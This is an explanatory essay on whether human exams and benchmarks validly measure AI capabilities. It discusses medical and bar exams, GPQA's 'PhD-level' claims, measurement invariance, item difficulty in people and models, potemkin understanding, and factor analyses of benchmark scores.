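Medicine has the clearest evidence of what an exam can miss. In 2023, GPT-4 passed practice versions of the American medical licensing exam, whose questions were behind a paywall and so less likely to be in its training data. Each question in such an exam describes a patient and includes the facts a doctor would need, but real patients don't know which facts those are.

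Andrew Bean led a study of this problem, *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (2026). Doctors wrote ten medical scenarios, and 1,298 people in the UK had to say what might be wrong and what to do about it, from treating it at home to calling an ambulance. The researchers randomly assigned people to use GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, or to a control group that could use whatever they normally would at home, such as a search engine.

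| | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right course of action |
|---|---|---|
| Models alone, given the full scenario | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| People using the models | less than 34.5% | less than 44.2% |

People with a model did no better than the control group on either measure. In the transcripts, some users left out important symptoms, and some didn't act on a correct suggestion from the model. Almost two thirds of the models' apparent diagnostic ability disappeared when a member of the public had to describe the problem and interpret the answer.

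The models in the study date from 2024, and newer ones may be better at asking follow-up questions. The participants were also only imagining an illness. But the study compares the same models on the same scenarios, so the gap comes from the conversation, not a lack of medical knowledge. A licensing exam that gives candidates all the facts in writing would not reveal this gap.

Human doctors' training covers this gap, because they spend years learning to take a patient's history. *MentalHospital* (2026) compared 12 language models with psychiatric clinicians and trainees in simulated consultations. Trainees beat the strongest specialised medical model, Baichuan-M2, by an average of 27 percentage points on five objective measures of clinical skill, and experts beat it by 37. The experts' interviews were also more professional than those of the best models. But raters scored the best models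 higher than the experts on the appropriateness of the proposed treatment and on expressed empathy, where the experts scored very low. A weaker interviewer can therefore still write a better treatment plan, which a single pass mark for both skills would hide.

### What "PhD-level" means

Some claims that a model matches a human credential don't involve an exam. When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, its chief executive, Sam Altman, compared using it to talking to a PhD-level expert in any subject. No university awards a doctorate for a test score, so the claim has to rest on benchmarks that compare models with experts.

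The most common of these is GPQA, a 2023 set of 448 multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. Experts, defined as people who had or were working towards a doctorate in the question's field, got 65% right. People with similar qualifications in other fields got 34%, despite having web access and spending over half an hour on each question. Guessing would give 25%. A "PhD-level" score on this test could therefore be 65% or 34%, depending on whether the PhD is in the question's field.

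In September 2024, OpenAI first claimed that one of its models, o1, had outscored experts on GPQA. It used the hardest part of the test, the 198-question Diamond set. The original experts' answers had helped decide which questions went into this set, so comparing o1 with them would have been partly circular. OpenAI instead recruited new experts with PhDs, who scored about 70%, while o1 scored about 78%. OpenAI said this did not make o1 more capable than a PhD "in all respects", only better at some problems that a PhD would be expected to solve. The best models have since scored above 90%.

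A doctorate certifies the ability to do original research, which GPQA does not test. A doctoral student has to find a question that nobody has answered, work on it for several years, abandon the approaches that fail and persuade examiners that the result is new and correct. Every GPQA question has a known answer, which is one of four options on the page. A model can score well on these questions without being able to do research. It is natural to expect the two abilities together because human experts acquire both through the same training.

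Comparing models to PhDs also understates their breadth. A person with a PhD is an expert in one small area, while a single model can beat specialists at questions in all three of GPQA's sciences. No human qualification describes this combination of skills, which is a good reason to report the score and the comparison group instead of a degree.

### What exams are good for

Credentials are easier for the public to interpret than benchmarks that AI researchers write. Most people have some idea what a bar exam demands, but almost nobody outside the field knows whether 62.7% on ARC-AGI-3 is impressive. A lawyer who reads that a model cited laws that don't exist can judge how serious that is without knowing anything about AI.

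Exams also have pass marks. The Polish one, for example, helps determine who may rule on public contracts. These marks are partly a matter of convention, as the 13-point difference between Alabama and Arizona shows, and regulators chose them for people who had already met the other requirements. But they still reflect a decision about how much knowledge is enough. Most benchmarks involve no such decision, so a score of 80% doesn't by itself show whether a model knows enough for a given purpose.

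Finally, examiners write their questions without current models in mind. AI researchers often keep only the questions that today's models get wrong, so a low score may reflect how they chose the questions more than how hard the subject is for models. A new bar exam doesn't have this bias, and it has fresh questions and experienced markers. A model's results can also be compared directly with those of people who sat the same paper, as in Thailand.

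These advantages make exams most useful for showing that a model isn't ready for a job. The Polish models could not write a sound judgment for a case that the jury had set for human applicants, so nobody needed to try them on real disputes to know that they weren't ready to decide them. The next test for a model that passes should cover skills that a human candidate would normally have shown during training, such as getting the facts from a confused client.

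## Why can the same score mean different things in a person and a model?

A score supports the same conclusion about two groups only under *measurement invariance*. This condition holds if, among test takers with the same ability, the chance of each answer does not depend on which group they belong to. William Meredith gave the standard definition in 1993. If *X* is the answer, *θ* the ability and *g* the group, then for every answer, ability and group

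P(*X* | *θ*, *g*) = P(*X* | *θ*)

An American pupil who knows the rules of baseball is more likely to solve a maths problem about baseball scores than a Polish pupil who is just as good at maths but has never seen a game. Invariance fails for that problem, and the Polish pupil looks worse at maths than she is. Invariance doesn't require equal average scores, though. If the American pupils really were better at maths, they could do better on every question without violating it.

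Researchers often check invariance with a simple model of the score on question *i*:

*X*ᵢ = *α*ᵢ + *λ*ᵢ*θ* + *ε*ᵢ

Here *α*ᵢ sets how easy the question is, *λ*ᵢ (the *loading*) is how strongly the answer depends on the ability, and *ε*ᵢ is chance. The baseball problem has a lower *α* for Polish pupils. If *λ* differs between two groups, the question reveals more about ability in one group than in the other.

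### Equal totals, opposite answers

Psychologists call it *differential item functioning* when people of equal ability from different groups have different chances of answering a question correctly. A total score can hide this. For example, a pharmacology exam might have ten questions that test recall, such as the usual dose of a drug, and ten that take several steps, such as adjusting that dose for a patient with failing kidneys who takes two other medicines.

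| Invented example | Recall (out of 10) | Multi-step (out of 10) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person | 5 | 9 | 14 |
| Model | 9 | 5 | 14 |

A hospital that needs help with complicated prescriptions would expect the same from both, and would be wrong.

One person and one model are too few for a statistical test. Suppose instead that 200 people and 200 models all scored 14, and that 50% of the people and 90% of the models knew a particular dose. For that question, a statistician would fit the equation

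log(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = *a* + *bθ* + *cg*

where *p* is the chance of a correct answer, *θ* is the ability estimated from the whole exam, and *g* is 1 for a model and 0 for a person. Invariance requires *c* to be zero. In this example the odds of a correct answer are 1 to 1 for people and 9 to 1 for models, so *c* is log 9, or about 2.2.

A question that fails this test isn't necessarily bad. Maeda and Lu (2025), in *Finding Words Associated with DIF*, studied 42,180 questions written for American school tests. Many of the words associated with differential functioning came from minor topics that the tests cover on purpose. The pharmacology exam should likewise include both questions that pass and questions that fail, but it is a mistake to add them up and treat a person's 14 and a model's 14 as the same result.

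Invariance can fail even when all the test takers are models. *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?* (2026) compared how hard questions are for language models in English and in other languages. An average of 48.3% of the questions in MGSM, a translated set of school maths problems, differed significantly in difficulty from their English versions, after allowing for overall differences between the languages. The figure was 31.8% for MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test of academic and professional knowledge. If translation alone can change the relative difficulty of questions, invariance between models and people is not a safe assumption.

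### The case against human tests

*Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests, Develop Principled, AI-specific Tests instead* (Sühr, Dorner and colleagues, 2026) compares evaluating AI with human tests to putting a heart rate monitor on a robot arm. The monitor may show a number, but a reading of zero would not mean that the robot is dead.

One argument concerns *population mismatch*. Psychologists choose and weight a test's questions using answers from a particular population, such as English-speaking adults. They wouldn't give young children the SAT, an American university entrance test, because it was made for older teenagers. A language model differs even more from the people a test was designed for, so its answers may not relate to the ability being tested in the same way theirs do.

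The other part is *construct mismatch*, where the ability or trait itself doesn't carry over from people to models. Human personality, for example, consists of differences in how people think, feel and behave. Recalibrating a personality test on models wouldn't help if models had nothing that corresponded to human personality. *Large Language Model Psychometrics* (2025), a review of psychological testing of models, also treats this as a foundational concern.

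Sühr and colleagues illustrate the problem with a statement from a standard personality test, "Is inventive, finds clever ways to do things", which is meant to measure open-mindedness. That trait explained 36% of the variation in answers in a sample of 470 people, but about 6% in 100 runs of GPT-4. These percentages are the squares of the statement's loadings on the trait, which were 0.60 for people and 0.25 for GPT-4.

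Average scores can hide such a difference. About half the statements in a personality test are reversed, so that agreeing with them lowers the score. On a scale from 1 to 5, a model that answers 4 to everything gets 4 on the ordinary statements and 2 on the reversed ones. Its average is 3, which is typical for a human, but it has agreed with both a statement and its opposite. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) describes an earlier experiment in which three models showed this bias toward agreeing, by up to 1.5 points.

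This is good evidence against giving models personality questionnaires, but weaker evidence against giving them exams. Exam questions have right answers, unlike personality questions, so a model that gets an equation right has solved it, whatever trait lies behind the answer. The GPT-4 result also depends on treating 100 runs of one model as 100 people, which Sühr and colleagues admit is disputable. They had to drop 18 of the 60 statements because GPT-4 gave the same answer to them in every run.

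The computer scientist Moritz Hardt defends benchmarks by pointing to the kind of stable rankings described earlier. Sühr and colleagues accept that benchmarks can rank models, but reply that the rankings are stable only among models with the same training data. A person's education is very different from any model's training, so a person who beats a model on one test may lose to it on another that looks similar.

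An exam can also be useful as a sample of questions without measuring any human trait. This defence is sound, but it means giving up the claim that makes exam results newsworthy, which is that the model has the abilities of a successful human candidate.

Designing tests specifically for AI would not be easy either. Psychologists calibrate a test on a representative sample, and nobody knows what a representative sample of language models would be. One public leaderboard lists about 4,500 models, many of them variants of the same few. A single model could count as one test taker, or as a whole population if it is given different instructions. Sühr and colleagues list these as open problems, so their alternative is still a research programme.

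### Are the same questions hard for both?

If people and models differed only in ability, questions that are hard for people would generally be hard for models too. Researchers have tested this mainly because they hope models can replace the students who try out new exam questions.

Liu, Bhandari and Pardos (*Leveraging LLM-Respondents for Item Evaluation*, 2024) had six models answer college algebra questions. Säuberli, Frassinelli and Plank (*Do LLMs Give Psychometrically Plausible Responses in Educational Assessments?*, 2025) gave 18 open models 1,053 multiple-choice questions, about half from American school tests and half from Cambridge reading tests for learners of English. They measured how easy a question was for a model by the probability the model gave to the correct option. Xiong, Walker and Jiang (*LLMs as Judges and Examinees for Medical Item Difficulty Prediction*, 2026) did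 the same with 13 open models and two American medical licensing exams.

| Questions | Models | Correlation with difficulty for people |
|---|---|---|
| College algebra | GPT-3.5 | 0.83 |
| Cambridge reading, intermediate level | 18 open models | 0.32 to 0.56 |
| Doctors' licensing exam | Best of 13 open models | 0.33 |
| Physician assistants' licensing exam | Best of 13 open models | 0.39 |

A correlation of 1 would mean a perfect match, and 0 would mean no relation. The Cambridge row shows the best result Säuberli and colleagues obtained. On the American school tests, the correlations were mostly weaker, and larger models were not clearly closer to people. On some fourth-grade history questions, certain models were more confident when the question was harder for the pupils. A few such results could be due to chance, since the study made many comparisons.

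A low correlation does not always show that models differ from people. When Xiong and colleagues looked only at whether a model's answer was right or wrong, the highest correlation with difficulty fell to 0.27 on both exams. But a single candidate's right and wrong answers also follow difficulty only loosely. In a simple statistical model with a typical spread of difficulty, an average candidate's answers would correlate with difficulty at about 0.4. The school results are harder to explain this way, because Säuberli and colleagues used each model's confidence and adjusted it to resemble the human answers as closely as possible.

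The algebra result shows why the order of difficulty matters more than its level. Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2026) report in *Aligning LLM-Simulated and Human Examinees for Psychometric Calibration* that GPT-3.5 put the questions in nearly the human order, but its difficulty estimates were off by about 1.9 points on a scale from −2 to 2. An error in level alone would be compatible with invariance, because every question is easier for a more able test taker, but invariance fails if a question is among the easiest for people and among the hardest for models.

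Zhou and colleagues also tried to make models answer like pupils, using 15 fraction problems that 536 pupils had done. When they asked Gemini 3.0 Flash to answer as a typical pupil would, the order of difficulty in its answers had a correlation of only 0.24 with the pupils' order. They then told it which of five skills each imaginary pupil had, such as borrowing from a whole number, and the correlation rose to 0.86. With realistic proportions of each kind of pupil, it reached 0.90. A model can therefore imitate human mistakes if it is told which skills a pupil has, but this doesn't mean its own mistakes resemble human ones.

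### Defining a concept and using it

People judge models' abilities from a few answers, much as they judge each other's. Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024) studied this with a survey in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?* Participants estimated how likely a model was to answer a question correctly, saw how it had answered a different question, and could then change their estimate. The survey collected 18,972 of these judgements on questions from 79 tasks.

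The researchers explain the danger with two imaginary models. One can do only arithmetic, while the other can do arithmetic and multivariable calculus but not single-variable calculus, which is simpler. The second model is better, but a user who sees it solve a hard calculus problem will trust it with easy ones and get wrong answers. A user who understands the first model's limits will avoid such errors. In the survey data, when mistakes had serious consequences, larger models such as GPT-4 could do worse than smaller ones on the questions people would choose to give them, because people became overconfident in the larger models.

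That result concerns the models of 2023 and earlier. Vafa and Mullainathan later co-wrote *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis et al., 2025), a study of the models' own mistakes. It first explains why a short exam works for people. Someone who thinks a haiku has lines of five, eight and five syllables will get every haiku wrong in the same way, so one or two questions are enough to reveal the mistake.

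They define a *keystone* as a minimal set of questions that no person can answer correctly without understanding the concept correctly. A model has *potemkin understanding*, named after the fake villages of Russian legend, if it answers the keystone correctly but does not understand the concept correctly. An exam made of keystones is valid for models if they misunderstand concepts only in the ways people do. It would also be valid if models misunderstood concepts in some non-human ways, as long as its questions caught those misunderstandings.

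Mancoridis and colleagues tested seven models on 32 concepts from literature, game theory and the psychology of bias, using the definition of each concept as its keystone. The models defined the concepts correctly 94.2% of the time. The table shows how well they used the concepts they had defined correctly.

| Task | Wrong answers |
|---|---|
| Decide whether something is an example | about 28% |
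| Produce an example that meets certain conditions | 40% |
| Edit something so that it becomes, or stops being, an example | 40% |

The study doubles the error rate so that guessing would score 1, and reports the first result as a "potemkin rate" of 0.55. In one case GPT-4o explained an ABAB rhyme scheme correctly, wrote a line that didn't rhyme, and then recognised that it didn't. Requiring a model to classify some examples correctly, as well as define the concept, helped only a little.

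They also had models grade their own work. After answering an MMLU question correctly, a model wrote related questions, answered them and marked the answers in a separate conversation. The marking was wrong or inconsistent about 31% of the time. In a simpler test, a model produced an example of a concept and later had to say whether the example fit the concept. GPT-4o contradicted itself 32% of the time, but o3-mini, a newer reasoning model, did so less than 2% of the time.

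The study's main weakness is that no people took the tests. Many students can recite the definition of a Nash equilibrium, a standard idea in game theory, but fail to find one. The researchers give examples of mistakes that they think nobody who understood the concept would make, and the rhyme is a convincing example. But without a human error rate for the same tasks, the 28% and 40% figures don't show how much wider the gap between defining and using a concept is in models than in people. Both figures also apply to models that are now at least a year and a half old.

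### Where the differences come from

One possible cause is how much models have read, as Narayanan and Kapoor argued about exams. Researchers have shown that models benefit when the questions were in the training data, as with SWE-bench. Sühr and colleagues also cite evidence that models do better when the correct answer is a common piece of text. The language comparison fits this explanation too, since the MGSM problems changed most in Swahili and Telugu, which have much less text online than English, but bad translations could produce the same pattern. It is still a conjecture that wide reading explains high scores on genuinely new exam questions.

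Models make some mistakes that people don't, as GPT-4o's rhyme shows. It is much less certain how often current models make these mistakes, and whether they do so often enough to undermine an exam result.

A model can also attempt a question as many times as someone will pay for, starting afresh each time, whereas a person remembers earlier attempts. If a model solves a problem on 20% of its attempts and the attempts are independent, it will solve it at least once in ten attempts 89% of the time (1 − 0.8¹⁰). A score that counts the best of ten attempts is not comparable with that of a person who had one. Repeated runs of one model also vary much less than people do, so a hundred runs are a poor substitute for a hundred people. Zhou and colleagues cite an experiment in which OpenAI's o1 got 99% of the questions right whatever kind of student it was meant to simulate.

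Finally, some abilities go together in people but not in models. Anyone who can solve a doctoral-level chemistry problem can also answer a simple question about which of two events came first. Models have often failed at the easier task, and the psychiatric consultations described earlier showed a similar split between interviewing a patient and planning treatment. This separation is well documented, but whether it will last is conjecture, and some of the best-known gaps have closed.

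### Three attempts at a common scale

The General-Purpose AI Policy Lab, a research group, put people on the scale behind Epoch AI's index by entering groups of people into the database as if they were models. Its estimates look sensible:

| Group or model | Estimated capability |
|---|---|
| Average human | 0.55 |
| Skilled generalist | 1.54 |
| Domain expert | 2.54 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2.54 |
| GPT-5 | 2.81 |
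| Committee of domain experts | 2.97 |
| Top performer | 4.53 |

These figures leave out 8 of the 38 benchmarks, mostly common-sense tests that are easy for people and have been hard for models. When the Lab included all 38, the average human ranked above the experts. Epoch's method estimates a benchmark's difficulty mainly from how models do on it, so people got a lot of credit for common sense. Missing data made this worse, because average people had no scores on the hardest science tests. After the Lab filled in the missing scores with guesses, most of the expert groups moved back above the average human. The average human still ranked higher than seemed right.

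The mapping assumes that benchmarks have the same order of difficulty for people and models. The Lab removed the benchmarks where this was clearly false, which partly explains why the order in the table looks sensible. The human data are also limited, with only two to four scores for most groups. One of the scores for skilled generalists is 21.9% on the Diamond set of GPQA, the science test discussed earlier. That is worse than guessing, because the set favours questions that such people had already got wrong. The claim that Gemini 2.5 Pro equals a domain expert is therefore rough, and it applies only to technical and scientific tests.

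ADeLe, short for "annotated demand levels", rates each question on 18 separate dimensions, such as logical reasoning, attention and knowledge of the natural sciences, from 0 (no demand) to 5 or more. A language model assigns the ratings using written descriptions of each level. The researchers then measure how a model's success rate falls as the demand rises, which gives the model a profile of 18 abilities. Adding a new model to the comparison doesn't change the other models' profiles, whereas it can change every score on Epoch's index.

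The ADeLe Team used these profiles to predict which questions 15 models would get right. Given one question that a model had answered correctly and one that it hadn't, the method rated the first as more likely to be answered correctly 73% to 85% of the time, depending on the model, even on kinds of task that were new to the method. The team also compared what 14 benchmarks are said to test with what their questions demand. They found no overlap for nine of them, including the SAT and the LSAT, an American law school entrance test. This result may be due as much to the strictness of the comparison as to the tests.

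ADeLe assumes that a question's demands are the same whoever answers it. Its developers suggest that the basic abilities it measures may apply to people, animals and machines alike. The predictions support this for models, but none of the 15 test takers was a person. The levels also describe difficulty in human terms, and for most knowledge dimensions they follow the stages of education, so a fact from a postgraduate course rates higher than one from secondary school. A model trained on both textbooks may recall the two facts equally easily.

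*From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales* (2026) tries to connect the ADeLe levels to people. It defines a question's level as

*L* = −log_B(*p*)

where *p* is the share of the world's population that would answer correctly and B sets the size of a step. If B is 10, a question that one person in 100 can answer is at level 2. Nobody has tested a random sample of the world's population, so the researchers start with the results of real test takers and have a language model adjust them. Models have a mixed record at this kind of judgement. In *Take Out Your Calculators* (2026), their direct estimates of how many American pupils would solve a maths problem had almost no correlation with the real figures. Xiong and colleagues got better results from the more recent Claude Opus 5, whose difficulty ratings for the two medical exams had correlations of 0.44 and 0.49 with the real difficulty.

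The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries that advises governments on policy, uses expert judgement to rate AI on nine scales for abilities such as language, social interaction and creativity. Each of these AI Capability Indicators has five levels, from problems that AI has already solved to performance that matches every aspect of the human ability. A core group of 30 specialists developed the scales, and 25 other researchers reviewed them. Experts assign the levels using whatever evidence exists, because many abilities have no good test for both people and machines. The first ratings date from November 2024, so they don't cover today's models.

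This approach avoids some problems with exam scores, since an expert can take account of a failure that a test would miss. But it assumes that human abilities are the right categories for AI, and that a system at one level can also do everything at the levels below, which is often untrue of language models. There is no statistical check on either assumption, because the levels don't come from test results. The OECD acknowledges that the human standard also varies. Some scales compare AI with an average person and others with an expert, so the same level on two scales can represent very different amounts of human skill.

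## Do the measures agree, and can theory say which to trust?

With scores from many models on many benchmarks, researchers can look for a small number of abilities that would explain which scores go together. Psychologists developed this method, *factor analysis*, for human intelligence tests. It starts from the equation

*x* = *Lf* + *e*

Here *x* is a list of one AI model's scores on all the benchmarks, and *f* is a shorter list of its abilities, or *factors*, which nobody can observe directly. *L* is a table of loadings, which are numbers for how strongly each score depends on each ability. Anything peculiar to a single benchmark, such as confusing instructions or luck, goes into *e*. The loadings might look like this:

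| Invented example | Factor 1 | Factor 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics | 0.8 | 0.1 |
| Word problems | 0.7 | 0.2 |
| Geography quiz | 0.1 | 0.8 |

Both mathematics tests depend strongly on factor 1, which is evidence of convergent validity, and the geography quiz hardly depends on it, which is evidence of discriminant validity. If the two factors are uncorrelated and all the scores have the same spread, the correlation between two tests is the sum of the products of their loadings. The mathematics tests then correlate at 0.8 × 0.7 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.58, but the competition and the quiz at only 0.8 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.16.

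Researchers have to name the factors in a factor analysis themselves. In an *exploratory* analysis, they do this afterwards, based on which tests have high loadings on each factor. In a *confirmatory* analysis, they decide beforehand which tests belong to which ability. This is stricter, because the data may not fit that grouping.

### One ability or three?

Burnell, Hao and colleagues (2023), in *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities*, analysed the scores of 29 GPT-3-era models on 27 tasks. The average correlation between tasks was 0.56. Three factors, which they named comprehension, language modelling (predicting the next word) and reasoning, explained 82% of the variation in scores. Models trained to follow instructions tended to be better at reasoning but worse at language modelling, which suggests that these are separate abilities.

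The sample had only 29 models, and 17 of them were versions of GPT-3 or came from one company, Cohere. The three factors also fit the data poorly, with a score of 0.70 on a standard index of fit where psychologists usually want at least 0.90.

Ilić and Gignac (2023) used a much larger sample in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*. They took 3,862 models from a public leaderboard and removed near-duplicates, leaving 591. They planned a confirmatory analysis of 12 tests, using four abilities from a theory of human intelligence: reasoning, mathematical knowledge, reading and subject knowledge.

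The plan failed because the calculation gave impossible results (negative variances). The correlations show part of the problem. Ilić and Gignac had classed HellaSwag, in which a model picks the most plausible continuation of a scene, as a reasoning test, but it correlated at 0.95 with a reading test and at only 0.45 with one of the other reasoning tests. The lowest correlation, 0.35, was between two tests that both used elementary mathematics questions from MMLU.

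A general factor explained 65.6% of the variation in the models' scores on the 12 tests, and there was a weaker factor for reading and subject knowledge. The average correlation between tests was 0.73. In people, a general factor usually explains 40% to 50% of the variation, and tests correlate at about 0.45 to 0.50. The tests may explain part of the gap. Models don't get tired, so they can take very long tests that give consistent scores, and these 12 tests covered a narrower range of skills than a full human intelligence test.

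*Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto, 2024) applied a related method, principal component analysis, to the scores of 77 models. This method finds the weighted sum of scores that captures the most variation, then the one that captures the most of what remains, and so on. The first component explained nearly 80% of the variation, and the first three about 97%. These percentages are not directly comparable with those from factor analysis, because principal component analysis has no *e*, so it counts each benchmark's quirks as ability.

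Ruan and colleagues aimed to predict scores rather than explain them. They used the components of models weaker than GPT-3.5 to accurately predict how well GPT-4 would do at tasks with many steps. A component can therefore be useful even if nobody knows what it measures.

According to the *ADELE technical blog*, the studies reached different answers because they did not meet the preconditions for this kind of analysis. One precondition is a set of tests that covers most of the relevant abilities. Psychologists took decades to assemble such a set for people.

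### Is the general factor just size?

Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, suspects that the general factor in language models mostly reflects their size. Ruan and colleagues had found that, among models of the same family, the first component rises almost linearly with the logarithm of the computing power used in training. Age would have a similar effect if every pupil in a school took the same reading and mathematics tests. The scores would correlate strongly because older pupils do better at both, and a factor analysis would find a large general factor that mostly reflected age.

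Kearns's *structured capabilities model* adds size to the equation. Each ability becomes

*f* = *w* log *n* + *u*

where *n* is the number of parameters (the values a model learns in training), *w* is how fast the ability grows with size, and *u* is the part of the ability that size doesn't explain. Two models of the same size can therefore have different abilities, and *e* still absorbs the quirks of each benchmark.

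Kearns also changed how the analysis relates scores to ability. On a multiple-choice test, a weak model scores about as well as guessing and no model can score above 100%, so the relationship should be an S-shaped curve rather than a straight line. The analysis therefore replaces the score *b* with log((*b* − *c*) / (1 − *b*)), where *c* is the score from guessing.

The data were the scores of 4,395 models on 19 multiple-choice tasks from BIG-Bench Hard, a set that includes logic puzzles and detecting sarcasm. Kearns fitted the equation with and without each change:

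| Version | Share of the common variation explained by the largest factors |
|---|---|
| Straight line, without size | 72%, 16% |
| S-shaped curve, without size | 41%, 37%, 14% |
| S-shaped curve, with size | 41%, 36%, 14% |

The dominant factor disappears, and Kearns concludes that it was an illusion due to size. But the table suggests that the S-shaped curve split the factor, because the split appeared before size was added.

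The evidence on fit is also mixed. Adding size to the S-shaped version improved two measures that weigh accuracy against complexity, but slightly worsened the measures of how closely the equation reproduces the data. One of these, the index on which Burnell and colleagues' factors scored 0.70, fell from 0.984 to 0.978.

Model size explains some of the agreement between tests. When Kearns adjusted the scores for size, the average correlation between tasks fell from 0.64 to 0.48. Most of the agreement remained, although the number of parameters is a crude measure of scale and a better one might explain more. In Ilić and Gignac's data, size correlated at 0.54 with the general factor, so it accounted for only about 29% of the variation in that factor.

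An ability could correlate perfectly with model size and still be real, just as older pupils really are better at mathematics. The objection that scores track size matters most when someone uses a high correlation between two tests as evidence that both measure reasoning, since anything that improves with size would correlate with them too.

Kearns also tested whether the new factors predict scores on an unfamiliar task. Kearns used the equation to estimate each model's abilities from 18 of the tasks, then used the 80% of models that scored lowest on the remaining task to learn how scores on it depend on those abilities. The resulting predictions for the top 20% had an average squared error of 1.16, compared with 1.47 for Ruan and colleagues' method and 3.56 for size alone.

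The new factors' advantage over Ruan and colleagues' method is weak evidence. They did better on 12 of the 19 tasks, but the difference is not statistically significant (*p* = 0.64), and about 70% of the advantage comes from a single task about the order of events. Both methods outperform size alone by a much larger margin, so the scores contain information about ability that the number of parameters doesn't.

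### What remains after the general factor

Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* repeats the component analysis with newer models, up to GPT-5, and the benchmarks behind Epoch's index. The first component explains about half the variation. It gives positive weights of similar size to very different benchmarks, so it looks like a general capability.

The second component was only borderline significant. Models scored high on it if they were good at working through tasks on a computer but relatively bad at vision and very hard mathematics. Versions of Claude had the five highest scores, and GPT-5 and other OpenAI models had the lowest, so Epoch calls the component "Claudiness". Anthropic has focused on training Claude to write software with little supervision, so the component may reflect one company's priorities more than a natural division between abilities.

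Differences in training can also make two benchmarks rank the same models differently. Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025) argue that one family of models may seem better than another only because its developer trained it more on the kind of task in the test. A pupil who has practised past papers has a similar advantage over an equally able pupil who hasn't.

Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026), in *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, tried to remove this advantage by training every model on the same examples from a benchmark before testing it. Zhang (2026) reports that without this step, the average agreement between two benchmarks' rankings was a Kendall's tau of 0.52, across 61 models and 24 benchmarks. This means that two benchmarks typically ranked roughly one pair of models in four in opposite orders. The training raised the figure to 0.76, or about one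 disagreement in eight pairs, according to Paper Notes' *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, a summary of the research. After the training, a single number per model was nearly enough to reproduce the whole table of scores.

*Train-before-test* needs training examples for every benchmark, but many benchmarks lack them. *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks* (2026) describes a version that trains on one question and then adapts the model using the test questions. This version also made the rankings on the mathematics benchmarks GSM8K and MathQA much more similar.

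These results suggest that much of the disagreement between benchmarks comes from unequal preparation. They don't show that the adjusted ranking is right for every purpose. Zhang and colleagues recommend it for comparing what models could achieve after further training, and ordinary testing for judging whether a model is ready to use. A company that wants to use a model as it comes has little reason to care how well the model would do after more training.

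### Why agreement is weak evidence

Epoch describes two possible worlds. In the "deep" world, one underlying ability makes a model better at everything. In the "contingent" world, abilities are unrelated and each takes separate work, but developers improve them all at the same time because customers want models that can do everything. Benchmark scores would look almost the same in both worlds.

The difference affects what we can infer from a score about untested tasks. In the deep world, a model with high scores in mathematics and programming should also be good at a new kind of legal work, but in the contingent world it might be bad at that work until its developer trained it to do it. Epoch thinks Claudiness is slight evidence for the contingent world, since Anthropic's progress with software didn't make Claude exceptional at advanced mathematics.

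The choice of models can also make unrelated tests agree. Suppose two scores each equal *T* + *s*, where *T* is the general progress of AI up to the model's release and *s* is a skill that has nothing to do with the skill in the other test. If *s* varies by the same amount in both tests, the correlation between them is

Var(*T*) / (Var(*T*) + Var(*s*))

In a sample covering many years, *T* might have four times the variance of *s*, so the correlation would be 4/5, or 0.8. Among models released within a few months of each other, *T* might have only a quarter of the variance of *s*. The correlation would then be 0.25/1.25, or 0.2, even though the tests are the same.

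Epoch AI gives a similar warning about its own figures. It found a median rank correlation of 0.79 between benchmarks in the same category, such as two mathematics tests, and 0.68 between benchmarks in different categories. The small gap is only weak evidence of discriminant validity. Some pairs of benchmarks shared as few as five models, and some covered a long period. METR's time horizons, for example, cover models from a version of GPT-2 in 2019 to Claude Opus 4.5 in 2025, and models that far apart will rank in the same order on almost any test.

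A shared format has a similar effect. Nine of Ilić and Gignac's 12 tests came from MMLU, where every question has four options. A model that is good at multiple-choice questions scores higher on all nine, whatever their subject. Factor analysis can't remove this advantage, because *e* absorbs only what is peculiar to one benchmark. A quirk that many benchmarks share becomes part of a factor, which researchers may then name after an ability.

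Agreement between measures is more convincing when the tests differ in format, the models are of similar size and age, and developers haven't trained the models for the tests. Epoch suggests checking whether an unusual new benchmark also correlates with general capability. But companies don't reveal everything their models have seen in training, so outsiders can't be sure which tasks are unusual for a model.

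### Can theory settle it?

Since correlations can't show what a factor is, some researchers look to a theory of the ability. Freiesleben argues that researchers should specify a nomological network, a theory of how the ability relates to other abilities and to test scores, before they write any questions. He starts from a theory of human intelligence that puts narrow tasks such as continuing a number sequence at the bottom, broad abilities such as reasoning in the middle, and a general factor at the top. Researchers would build a benchmark for each narrow task and check it against other benchmarks for the same task. They would then combine the results into a reasoning score and check whether it correlates with other measures as the theory predicts.

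Ilić and Gignac's confirmatory analysis was a partial test of this kind, since their four abilities came from the same theory. It failed, which could mean that the theory doesn't fit language models or that Ilić and Gignac assigned tests to the wrong abilities. HellaSwag may have been one of those tests. They counted it as a test of reasoning, while Burnell and colleagues labelled it domain knowledge and then found that it grouped with comprehension.

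The drawback of changing the theory instead is that it also changes what "reasoning" means, because in Freiesleben's account the network defines the ability. Researchers with different networks therefore mean different things by the word, and their tests could all be valid yet rank models differently.

Borsboom's account requires that a real ability produce the scores, and the right correlations are not enough. A thermometer, for example, gives a valid measure of temperature because heat makes the liquid inside it expand. Ice cream sales also rise on hot days and might correlate with many of the same things as thermometer readings, but they can't be used to measure a patient's temperature.

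The equation *x* = *Lf* + *e* fits equally well, with the same loadings, under both accounts. A supporter of Borsboom can treat *f* as a real property that produces the model's scores, and a supporter of networks can treat it as a summary of which scores go together.

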